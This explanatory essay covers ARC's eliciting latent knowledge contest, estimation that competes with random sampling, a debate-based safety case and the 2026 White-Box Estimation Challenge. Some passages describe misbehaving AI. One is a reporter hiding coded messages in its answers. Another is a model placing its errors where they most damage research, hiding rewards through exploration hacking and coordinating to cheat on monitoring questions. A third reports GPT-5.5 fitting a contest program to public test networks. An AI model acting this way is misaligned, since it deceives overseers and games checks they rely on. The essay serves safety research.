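In the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a proposal fails if anyone can describe a plausible situation in which it would go wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many mechanisms. Like the system in Christiano's story about the cameras, it predicts what the camera will show and picks actions whose predicted video people would like. If the video shows a safe diamond, the diamond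 may be safe, or a thief may have left a fake or tampered with the camera.

The predictor's calculations must reflect the difference somewhere, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. The problem is to extract this information.

An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on situations simple enough for them to know the right answer, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. They give the same answers when people can tell what happened, but when a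 theft leaves no visible sign, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

Nobody knows which reporter training would produce, and under ARC's rules this uncertainty is enough to reject the approach. The rules turn Christiano's search for failure stories into a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way the predictor and the people might reason, and a bad reporter that training might produce in that case. The builder can reply that the case is inconsistent or impossible, but not that it is unlikely. In the usual test case, both the predictor and the people reason with *Bayes nets*, networks of variables linked by probabilities. A person's net might have one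 variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real predictor to be this tidy, but they see no reason a good strategy should fail if it were.

The builder's next few strategies try to collect better training data:

- A person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then labels the data. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100. It passes the training but still misses any trick that relies on physics unknown to people.
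- AI assistants teach the operator new science. The breaker replies that *gradient descent*, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step, might acquire some knowledge far more cheaply than any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may cost much less to train than one that can also explain why.
- People adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. The breaker replies that the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

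Christiano and colleagues also wrote a self-contained problem statement. It requires a solution to train a new network with about as much computation as it took to train the original. The new network must run about as fast and predict about as well. When asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows", and write that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". In practice, the breaker has to argue that the network understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong and that it has the information to do better. Borderline cases don't count. For instance, if people believed that a miasma caused the flu and the network's calculations were about viruses, a strange answer about miasma would not refute a proposal. They did not expect a formal definition until someone had solved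 the problem. They thought they could manage without one because every strategy so far had failed in a case that nobody would dispute.

This is a good reason to use the criterion to reject proposals, but a weaker reason to use it to accept them. A proposal may have no known counterexample only because the people looking for one weren't imaginative enough.

### What the ELK contest measured

Outsiders tried the criterion in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win without solving ELK, but it had to survive every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need a new one. The rules listed nine features of a difficult test case. One was that no later action could reveal that tampering had occurred. The top prize was for a strategy that ARC had not considered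 and that either was especially promising or took a new idea to break.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first round, and eight of them received a total of $70,000. According to *ELK prize results*, also from ARC, the contest drew 197 proposals in all. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, and nobody won $50,000.

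ARC sorted about 90% of the proposals into families according to the counterexamples that broke them. These are some of the main ones:

| Proposal | Counterexample | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the stories that fit the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise reporters that would help someone predict what people believe | The reporter is a human simulator, scrambled so that nobody can reuse its parts | Honourable mention |
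| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | The reporter hides a coded message in its answers | Prize, if simple codes don't work |
| Require similar answers when the internal states are similar | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so adding "not" is a small change | Prize |
| Limit how much of the internal state the reporter reads | Predicting a person's belief takes less information than finding the truth | Prize |
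| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor adds a new way of predicting, and the easiest reporter for that part is a human simulator | Prize |

Entrants could not fully judge their own success. They could check their proposals against the published list of counterexamples, and many could have found that a known one applied. But a prize also depended on whether the breaker's reply was new, and only ARC could decide that.

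The coded messages show how fine the distinction could be. Some proposals failed because the reporter could hide a message in the wording of its answers. ARC thought such channels were nearly always available, so it gave these proposals only an honourable mention. Other proposals blocked the simple codes, so the reporter had to hide its message in the content of answers it was free to invent, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted this as a further pessimistic assumption about the world and awarded these proposals prizes. Another theorist could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere. For the proposals that limited what the reporter could read, ARC found a counterexample with the same structure as a published one, though not technically the same, and admitted that the right award was unclear. It also acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent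 standards between the two halves of the contest.

An outsider could therefore sometimes show without ARC's help that a proposal failed, but not that it succeeded. ARC had a counterexample to every family of prize-winning proposals it described, so all of those proposals failed under ELK's own rule. ARC awarded the prizes according to how hard the breaker had to work to find a counterexample. It said that several entries contained ideas new to it, but that most explored approaches it had also considered, and that the entries converged more than it had expected. This suggests that outsiders could understand the problem well enough to reproduce ARC's reasoning, which was one of the contest's aims.

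### Doing as well as sampling

By 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had random sampling as a benchmark for its work on explanations, so it relied much less on its own judgment to test that work. ARC writes in *Competing with sampling* that it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough.

ARC most wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a detector labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Developers could search for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, then train the model to make them less likely. They would need to estimate the probability repeatedly. If the probability is one in a billion, a million random inputs will almost certainly produce no catastrophe.

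ARC gives a simple example in which knowing the structure helps. The detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who saw only the detector's output would need about 10¹⁸ samples to expect one catastrophe. If they knew about the three conditions, they could estimate the probability of each from a million samples, about 3 million in all, and multiply the results.

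These figures are rough. A one-in-a-million event has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million samples, and if any of the three estimates is zero, so is their product. With 100 million samples for each condition, the product would typically be off by about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100 billion times as many samples to be as accurate. The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

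The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that an explanation good enough to match sampling always exists, though perhaps one that only an algorithm can use. Let M be an architecture, meaning the layout of a network, and let θ be the list of its weights. The network M_θ turns a string x of random bits into a number, and the task is to estimate the average of that number. ARC's first draft says that for every M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is an advice string π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

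- G runs in time at most proportional to 1/ε² times the time needed to run M_θ once;
- the squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(x);
- G is mechanistic.

G has to be at least as accurate as averaging 1/ε² random runs of the network, in about the same time. If ε is 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, so G's error must be at most 0.005, which is the typical error from averaging 10,000 random runs.

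The draft has a trivial solution, because the advice string can state the average and G can print it. ARC fixes this by splitting the input into a context c and random bits x. G must estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and the advice can't depend on c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to list in advice about as long as θ. The advice could still list all eight averages for a three-bit context, but the principle has to hold for every architecture, including those with long contexts.

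G's squared error only has to match sampling's on average over contexts c. Requiring this for every c would be too strict, since c might be an arbitrary program that M runs on x. G would then have to estimate the average output of even a worst-case program, with no advice about that program.

### The word "mechanistic"

ARC says it is willing to stand behind the repaired statement, although "mechanistic" has no formal definition. This gap matters because ordinary sampling, without any advice, already meets the time limit and, on average, the error bound. Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be true but would have nothing to do with explanations.

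Informally, ARC requires a solution to deduce the average from structure rather than generalise from examples. Suppose a network reads 100 bits, and the only useful information in the advice is a suggested average output of 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets a 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, because it has checked only 100 inputs and has no structural reason to treat the others as similar. This seems perverse, but ARC replies that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation, which the advice should have contained.

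So a mechanistic estimator may run the network, as long as it doesn't treat the results as representative. ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, although a simple calculation predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. There are two ways it could arise:

- Some gates may share inputs. For example, a calculation that treats gates as independent gives "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" a probability of 1/16. The correct figure is 1/8, because x₂ appears twice. The advice can point out such overlaps.
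- Only the first ten bits may matter, and by luck 502 of their 1,024 combinations may give a 1. The luck has no explanation. The advice therefore says only that ten bits matter, and the estimator tries all 1,024 combinations.

If the estimator has time for only 512 runs in the second case, it can assume that half of the untested combinations output 1 and do slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC aims only to match sampling in general. It *expects* the same estimator to do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure.

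The safety benefit depends on this expectation, because matching sampling isn't enough for rare events. The catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁸ has a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, and an estimator that outputs 0 has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, which meets the error bound for any budget up to 10¹⁸ samples. An estimator can therefore satisfy the principle on such a network while missing the catastrophe.

Importance sampling is a stronger rival than plain sampling. It draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton describes experiments that estimated how often a language model with one to four layers would give a particular word or fragment as its top prediction. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method had about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.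 ARC obtained the true values by running each model a billion times. The best method based on the model's internals beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling.

Hilton still thinks methods of this kind will fail in the worst case. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input seems to come from 2032, and testers might be unable to write a convincing newspaper from that year. But someone who looked inside the model might find the branch that checks the year. Wu and colleagues raise the standard in a later version of the conjecture. They propose that a mechanistic method can match *any* estimation procedure, provided it has the record of how training or some other process selected the weights.

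### Explanations that exist and explanations someone can find

The record of training matters because the principle as stated, like the no-coincidence conjecture, is only a claim that good advice exists. ARC concedes that such a claim isn't very useful on its face, and proposes a second version, "train and explain".

In this version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed into the weights θ. The seed determines the starting weights and which data is sampled at each step. The principle is now that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E, which receives the same seed, takes at most a constant factor longer than T and outputs the advice π. G must match sampling on average over seeds and contexts. Since E has the seed, it can follow training step by step and build the explanation as the structure forms. If E takes as long as T, explaining the network doubles the total computation time,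 which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

The statement still claims only that something exists, but now it is an algorithm. A proof might show that the explaining algorithm E exists without showing anyone how to write it. Developers would still be much better off, because they would need one such algorithm for each training method instead of a new search for each network.

Neither version requires G to check the advice. Suppose T tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. E can observe this but has no short proof of it, so G has to use the advice unchecked. ARC considered a version with verifiable advice, in which G could run longer by a factor equal to the length of θ. For a network with a million weights, G could take a million times as long, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice. ARC accepts unverified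 advice because the error bound already covers E and G together. This is sufficient if someone has proved the bound for the E in question. If people have only tested E, its advice might still wrongly describe three conditions as independent, and G couldn't detect the error.

### A guarantee with some failures left over

AISI's approach is to seek an *asymptotic guarantee*, which is a proof that a training process, given enough resources such as training time, network capacity and good human data, will produce a system whose behaviour meets some specification. The specification usually allows failures in a small fraction ε of cases.

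Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out how such a proof could support a decision to use a system. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre. It works for a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, in which it might do one or two weeks' worth of human work. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They would have to defend four claims:

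1. Debate training has come close to a *global equilibrium*, in which neither debater could do better by adopting a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the system is in use, the error rate stays below a slightly larger ε, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems about prover-estimator debate would help with the second claim, but they can't establish it alone. Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous computation that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers with much less computation, but that wouldn't show that the enormous computation's answers are true. For example, an argument might use a word in different senses at different steps, and a judge who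 sees only one step at a time wouldn't notice.

The first claim has a gap. Developers can observe that training has stopped producing improvements, but a debater might have avoided a strategy that would have earned a high reward, such as giving a good counterargument it did not want people to learn, so that training never reinforced it. This is called *exploration hacking*. To rule it out, developers need an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues prefer this problem to detecting "scheming" because reward is a defined number. They have several early ideas for solving it, but nobody yet has a robust method.

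Even if the first three claims hold, the model may still err in a fraction ε of cases. A bound on the average error rate doesn't limit where the errors fall, and a capable model with aims of its own might place them where they do the most damage. Suppose ε is one in a thousand, each run in the data centre involves 1,000 actions, and sabotaging the research takes ten bad actions in the same run. If errors fell at random, only about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions over 1,000 runs, and a model that could choose where to put them could sabotage 100 of those runs.

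Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible consequence. The developers then have to show that sabotage needs more bad actions than the system can take in one run. This works only if separate runs can't coordinate, which the resets are meant to prevent. But every run uses the same underlying system, so runs could coordinate without communicating if they all followed a rule such as "cheat when the question concerns monitoring". Buhl and colleagues list this kind of coordination among the things that could defeat their argument.

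They also suggest a version with numbers. Let ρ be the largest loss that a single decision can cause, k the delay before retraining and T the number of decisions. The total loss, compared with that of a fully aligned system, would then be at most about

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision shrinks towards zero. The second adds ρε′ per decision, however long training continues. This may be acceptable if no decision can do much harm, but if a single one can cause a disaster, ρ is enormous and even a very small ε′ is too large. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument doesn't work in such settings, which probably include the most dangerous superhuman systems.

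The UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems, includes several about these leftover cases: how developers can keep the error rate at ε after training, whether they can restrict what a system is able to do when it fails, and how bad the worst mistake could be given limits on an adversary's power. A theorist can't start on the last problem until someone defines how to measure harm. In a hospital, for example, a mistake could be anything from a typo in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. Buhl and colleagues hope that people make fewer mistakes about severe matters, so that the remaining errors would be minor. But if a model chooses its errors, the severe cases that people still get wrong would be more important than the general tendency. Buhl and colleagues themselves judge that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques".

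### Who can check, and what they would see

A proof is the easiest kind of solution for outsiders to judge. The theorists who corrected the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't need anyone's opinion about AI. Outsiders can also test whether an estimator matches sampling on a particular family of networks, by running each network many more times to get a reliable answer for comparison. They would have to ask ARC only if they disagreed about whether the estimator was mechanistic. With ELK, they would have to ask ARC whether a proposal counted as a solution at all.

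This matters more once AI systems do the solving. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* calls tasks "fuzzy" when they have no clear evaluation criteria and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. It argues that AI agents working on such tasks could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. Judging an ELK proposal seems to be such a task. An AI system could write thousands of proposals, and some would survive because they exhausted the breaker. A safety case built on an asymptotic guarantee has the same problem. Its theorem may be correct, but people still have to combine it with claims about judges, exploration and data centres, and the paper warns that correct results can be combined wrongly.

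Partial progress is easiest to see when there is a baseline. A method can beat sampling by a factor of two or a thousand, or match it on shallow networks but not on deep ones, and such comparisons also make a leaderboard possible. Under ELK's original rule, a proposal that fails in only one strange case gets no credit, so ARC had to invent a separate scale for its contest. Progress on asymptotic guarantees comes as theorems with weaker assumptions. Each theorem is a definite result, but it may not make any system safer to use while another of the four claims has no support.

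ELK handles trivial solutions better. It requires the new network to predict as well as the old one, which excludes obvious tricks such as replacing the predictor with one too weak to contain any hidden information. A human judge could reject any trick the wording missed. A formal statement has no such protection, so whoever writes it has to find the loopholes in advance, as ARC did when the advice string could contain the answer.

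A system could meet an asymptotic guarantee by never answering, since it would then never make a mistake. The completeness half of the debate theorem rules this out by guaranteeing that an honest prover can win, but only when the argument is stable. In the safety case, debate returns no answer to questions that lack a stable argument. If most questions in alignment research need unstable arguments, the system could satisfy the guarantee and still leave most of them unanswered.

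## What happened when one problem became a scored contest?

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned its comparison with random sampling into a public competition, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, run by the competition company AIcrowd. Like Wu and colleagues, entrants had to estimate a random MLP's average activations (neuron outputs) from its weights. A "white-box" method looks inside the network, but the rules allowed any method, including sampling.

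### The task, the score and the prizes

Each entry was a program that took the weights of a ReLU network and estimated every neuron's average activation over Gaussian random inputs. The grader ran the program on one network after another and scored only its estimates for the last layer. No formula gives the true averages, so the organisers ran each network about a billion times and used the resulting averages as the answer key.

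A software library counted each program's arithmetic operations. In Phase 1, a program could use 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network. Running one of those networks once takes about 2 × 256² × 32, or 4.2 million, operations, so the limit allowed about 65,000 runs. The organisers changed the networks' shape between rounds and rescaled the limit each time to keep it at about 65,000 runs.

The score for each network was

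score = E × max(0.1, C/B),

where E is the mean squared error of the last-layer estimates, C is the computation used and B is the budget. Lower is better. If a program went over budget, the grader replaced its estimates with zeros. (AIcrowd's page at first set the minimum factor at 0.5, but entrants in both phases reported scores that used 0.1.)

Plain sampling gets about the same score whether it uses the whole budget or a tenth of it, because with a tenth of the runs the squared error is ten times larger and the factor C/B is ten times smaller. In Phase 1 that score was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, which at full budget means a typical error of 0.0008 in averages of around 0.5.

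The error in a mechanistic estimate depends on its approximations, so repeating the estimate doesn't reduce the error. Such a method scores best by using little of the budget, but using less than a tenth earns no extra credit. AIcrowd included this limit so that inaccurate programs could not dominate by using very little of the budget.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists prizes worth $150,000. The three best scores would earn $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 in Phase 1, and twice as much in Phase 2. Each phase also had a prize for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 and then $20,000, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would award at its discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that it is most interested in mechanistic methods, and less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance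 optimisation and indecipherable code written by language models. ARC had no formal definition of "mechanistic", so it left that quality to human judgment and awarded the other $120,000 by score.

### What ARC wanted to find out

The Alignment Research Center says it ultimately wants to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testers could run the system on a huge number of inputs, but a highly intelligent system might recognise the tests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how mechanistic estimates might help. An estimator, guided by advice recorded during training, would predict how often a model fails catastrophically, even if nobody had ever seen it fail. Developers would then train the model to lower the predicted rate.

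Random networks are the first step in this plan. ARC's existing methods broke down as networks got deeper, and ARC was "very confident" that others could improve them. It also strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

ARC also wanted to see what language models would do with the problem. It noted that progress on some of its core questions now seemed possible by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which means making small changes and keeping those that improve a number. Language models were rapidly getting better at this. ARC encouraged entrants to use the models as much as they liked, though it wasn't sure it could learn anything general from programs the models had mostly written.

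### Phase 1 and the success of sampling

The warm-up round used networks with 256 neurons in each of eight hidden layers. The best entries appear to have been versions of ARC's own cumulant propagation, combined with small learned networks. For Phase 1, which opened on 18 June, the organisers kept the width and raised the number of hidden layers to 32. ARC expected the extra depth to favour new mechanistic ideas, but according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

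*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is the fullest account of these methods. Its author, a participant, read the other entrants' write-ups with the help of a language model. The census covers only what people chose to publish. Its first version mentions one entrant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. But the scores it gives for the two teams discussed next match those in the teams' own write-ups.

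The networks in the contest have no offsets, so doubling an input doubles every activation. An entrant can therefore calculate the effect of an input's length exactly and needs to sample only its direction. Random directions leave some regions crowded and others empty, so several teams replaced them with nearly the same fixed set. The complete set has 66,048 directions, made up of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and the opposite of each direction. Any two directions from different groups meet at about 86 or 94 degrees, which spreads them very evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a set of this kind and scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

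Entrants proved two theorems about these sets, both for an idealised model of infinitely wide networks with random weights. One entrant proved that, among all sets made of groups of perpendicular directions and their opposites, the expected error at every depth is smallest exactly when any two groups are related in this way. Another showed that for networks with 32 hidden layers, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions is more than 0.0233% better than the complete set. This result also covers sets that give some directions more weight than others, as long as no weight is negative.

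The entrants chose their directions before seeing any weights, so the theorems give precise results about how to sample a network without looking inside it, which is not the question ARC had asked. They also show that further progress has to come from reducing the compute each run needs, using negative weights or adapting the directions to the particular network.

Many entrants looked inside the network to save computation. In a deep ReLU network, some neurons are almost always off, and others are almost always on and behave like simple sums. A program can identify these neurons with a short calculation and then simplify or skip much of the work. Other entrants used a mechanistic estimate to correct a sampled one. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes one entry of this kind and another that was mechanistic. The first calculates the averages mechanistically up to the ninth layer, compares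 them with the sampled averages there and uses the difference to adjust the final answer. According to jamesrahenry, this reduced the squared error by 17.6%, with a margin of error from about 8% to 26%.

### How far behind the mechanistic entries were

Two participants each published a mechanistic entry and a sampling-based one, which makes the scores easy to compare. The *Phase 1 write-up* by one of them, jamesrahenry, gives the scores after the library changed how it weighted operations.

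| Entry | Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's own comparison | Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| jamesrahenry | Improved sampling | 3.1 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread directions | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi | Evenly spread directions with a mechanistic correction | 0.9 |
| Team Puffi | Mechanistic | 16.5 |
| jamesrahenry | Mechanistic | 17.7 |

Team Puffi's mechanistic entry scored about 18 times worse than the team's other entry and 2.5 times worse than plain sampling. The team acknowledged that it had not done well, but said they had wanted to try a mechanistic approach.

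Depth was the main reason. Team Puffi found that the squared error grows as the number of layers to the power 2.69 for third-order cumulant propagation and 4.13 for fourth-order. Wu and colleagues' conjecture predicts powers of 3 and 4. The team's own version, which kept only a compressed summary of the fourth-order information, had about half the error of the full fourth-order method and used roughly 1/200 of the compute. Phase 1 of the contest therefore did produce a mechanistic advance, though the new method could not win.

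Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, trained a program that passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer, with a learned component meant to supply what the formulas left out. After about ninety experiments, deleting the component turned out to change the predictions only in the fifth significant figure, though it had accounted for 61% of the computation. The entry scored 19.5 × 10⁻⁷, and jamesrahenry notes that it would have scored 15 × 10⁻⁷ without the component.

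The top of the public leaderboard is harder to interpret. Two entries scored 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Even the weaker one was about 60 times better than Team Puffi's best. Both disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the board in August, and jamesrahenry found no public explanation of how they worked. The entry then in first place scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and its method was unpublished. jamesrahenry suspects that it adapts its weighting of directions to each network, because its error is lower than the theorem allows for a fixed set of that size.

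When marius_binner asked in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* whether entrants might tailor their programs to the 50 public test networks, the organisers replied that only a later run on newly generated networks would count towards the prizes. Without this rule, storing known answers would be a trivial solution.

### What the language models did

Language models wrote much of the code and many of the write-ups. Pepper lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Another entrant reported using billions of tokens (the units of text a model processes) without personally editing a line of code. That entrant also wondered whether so many teams arrived at similar designs because they consulted similar models. This is plausible, since jamesrahenry counted four teams that independently built the same complete set of 66,048 directions. But the set is close to the best possible, so good mathematicians working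 without models might have chosen it too.

The models also looked for shortcuts. In one team, GPT-5.5 fitted the program to the public test networks. When the score improved suddenly, the entrant asked a second model to investigate, and it found the cause.

*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, gives the most detailed account of this way of working in Phase 2. Claude wrote every line of the program and the experiment scripts, while 504aldo, who competed alone, chose which directions to explore and what to submit. The account lists 25 failed ideas, each with a measurement and usually a suggested reason. It also marks Claude's unchecked explanations, as ARC asked in its guidelines.

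Other participants could then test the work. One tried to confirm 504aldo's report that part of the fourth-order information is nearly proportional to the covariances. In that participant's program, the relationship held almost exactly at the first layer but had nearly vanished by the fifteenth. The two had measured different quantities, and the exchange led 504aldo to correct a mislabelled claim. They could resolve this without asking ARC, which would have been difficult to do in the ELK contest. Publishing the code also allowed copying, and another participant counted 13 exact copies submitted from other accounts.

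### Changing the networks

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and cut the number of hidden layers to 16. They wrote that they wanted to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. In Phase 1, entries could use outside software, and its running time counted against them, but in Phase 2 all the arithmetic had to go through the library that counted computation. The organisers also cut each team's daily limit from 50 submissions to 10.

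The new shape made a large difference. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture is right, the error of a third-order method depends on the cube of the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio fell from 1/8 to 1/64, so the squared error should have fallen by a factor of 512. Team Puffi's Phase 1 measurements imply a squared error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for third-order propagation, and 504aldo's first third-order entry in Phase 2 had 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. That is a drop by a factor of about 270, reasonably close for two different programs. The same ratio also fits the warm-up round:

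| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | What did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Cumulant propagation with learned additions |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Mechanistic methods, on the public evidence so far |

Early in Phase 2, some entrants still found sampling useful. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), from late August, describes a blend of three parts mechanistic estimate to one part sampling, which scored 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ on a public set of networks. By 10 September, 504aldo had a mechanistic program with a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 50 times better. Sampling alone scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on these networks, roughly 200 times worse than 504aldo's program.

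The published third-order method would have used 3.7 times the budget. The ReLU step needs only two parts of the third-order table, and 504aldo reorganised the calculation to produce those parts using about half the budget. A rough fourth-order correction, based on one fitted number per layer, then halved the error, though nobody has explained why such a simple correction works so well.

Even so, 504aldo ranked only about tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard. The leaders had slightly smaller errors and used about 15% of the budget, compared with 504aldo's 25%. Their methods were unknown, but judging by their scores, the leaders probably used mechanistic programs too, since the best-known sampling methods were hundreds of times worse on these networks.

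Submissions closed on 17 October. A participant who asked about payments wrote that AIcrowd would announce the winners on 15 November. As of 5 December 2026, neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published final results for either phase, so which methods won Phase 2 and how many teams qualified for the final run are not yet known. The original schedule included a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 11 or 12 December.

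### Was sampling stronger than ARC thought?

Phase 1 suggests it was, at least for deep and fairly narrow networks. ARC had strongly expected mechanistic methods to win, but the published ones lost even to plain sampling. The entrants had money at stake and capable language models to help them, and many started from ARC's own code. Several independently measured the same obstacle, which makes it less likely that they had overlooked an easy improvement.

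But Phase 1 also tested sampling under conditions that favoured it. jamesrahenry compared plain sampling with a basic mechanistic method, giving both a much smaller compute budget, equivalent to 512 runs at width 256, and found them about equally accurate with 32 hidden layers. The Phase 1 budget was about 127 times larger. Sampling can always use more computation to reduce its error, but this mechanistic method can't.

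The scoring formula added to the mechanistic method's disadvantage. A method that takes as much compute as 512 runs uses about 0.8% of the compute budget, but the formula counted it as using 10%. So a method roughly as efficient as sampling would look about 13 times worse. The rule has a justification, because someone who needs an error of 0.0008 can reach it by taking more samples, but can't reach it with this mechanistic method however much compute they use. Still, the size of sampling's lead depended partly on the accuracy the organisers chose to reward.

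Phase 2 shows that the mechanistic advantage on wide networks, which Wu and colleagues had proved would appear eventually, is already very large at a width of 1,024 and 16 hidden layers. It also shows that outsiders could improve the method considerably, as ARC had hoped. It doesn't overturn the result for deep networks. The organisers chose the new network shape after seeing which methods had won, to help the ones that had lost.

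### Did the score reward the wrong work?

A different reading is that sampling won Phase 1 because the contest measured something sampling is good at. Estimating an average activation doesn't require finding rare events, so 65,000 runs do it well. The catastrophes in Winer's plan might be so rare that they never appear in 65,000 runs, and a more even set of directions would do little to help find them. Much of the effort in Phase 1, including both theorems, therefore improved a tool that ARC did not expect to use. But ARC had little reason to object, because it had said that people should ultimately use whichever methods perform best.

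The history of 504aldo's program is rough evidence that most of the progress in Phase 2 was of the kind ARC wanted. ARC's basic example program scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁷. Better tracking of the cumulants brought the score to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, a 37-fold improvement. A further factor of two came from doing nearly the same calculation with fewer operations, partly through a well-known fast method for multiplying matrices.

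The ranking was more sensitive to the other kind. Another entrant took 504aldo's published code, changed one constant in the matrix multiplication and improved the score by 3.5%. The change barely affected the estimates but moved the entry up 14 places, to around 80th. The prize for algorithmic contributions was a sensible precaution against this, but it made up only a fifth of the prize money.

ARC would have preferred a formal test that rewarded mechanistic methods automatically, and spent much of 2026 looking for one. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome. The proposed test adds up an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows from one run to two, three and so on. For random sampling, the squared errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, so their total is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator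 always achieves a finite total, which requires it to be slightly better than sampling in the long run. If so, researchers could ask AI systems to search for estimators with a finite total, without defining "mechanistic".

ARC found such estimators for several problems, including random logical formulas. Then, after about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, and ARC confirmed it with a proof checker. The main conjecture is therefore very likely false. The contest had already exposed a second weakness in the test. Evenly spread inputs, like those that did so well in Phase 1, often achieve a finite total too, though they are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues still sometimes give AI systems this test as a target, since many of their mechanistic estimators pass it, but they no longer treat it as a priority.

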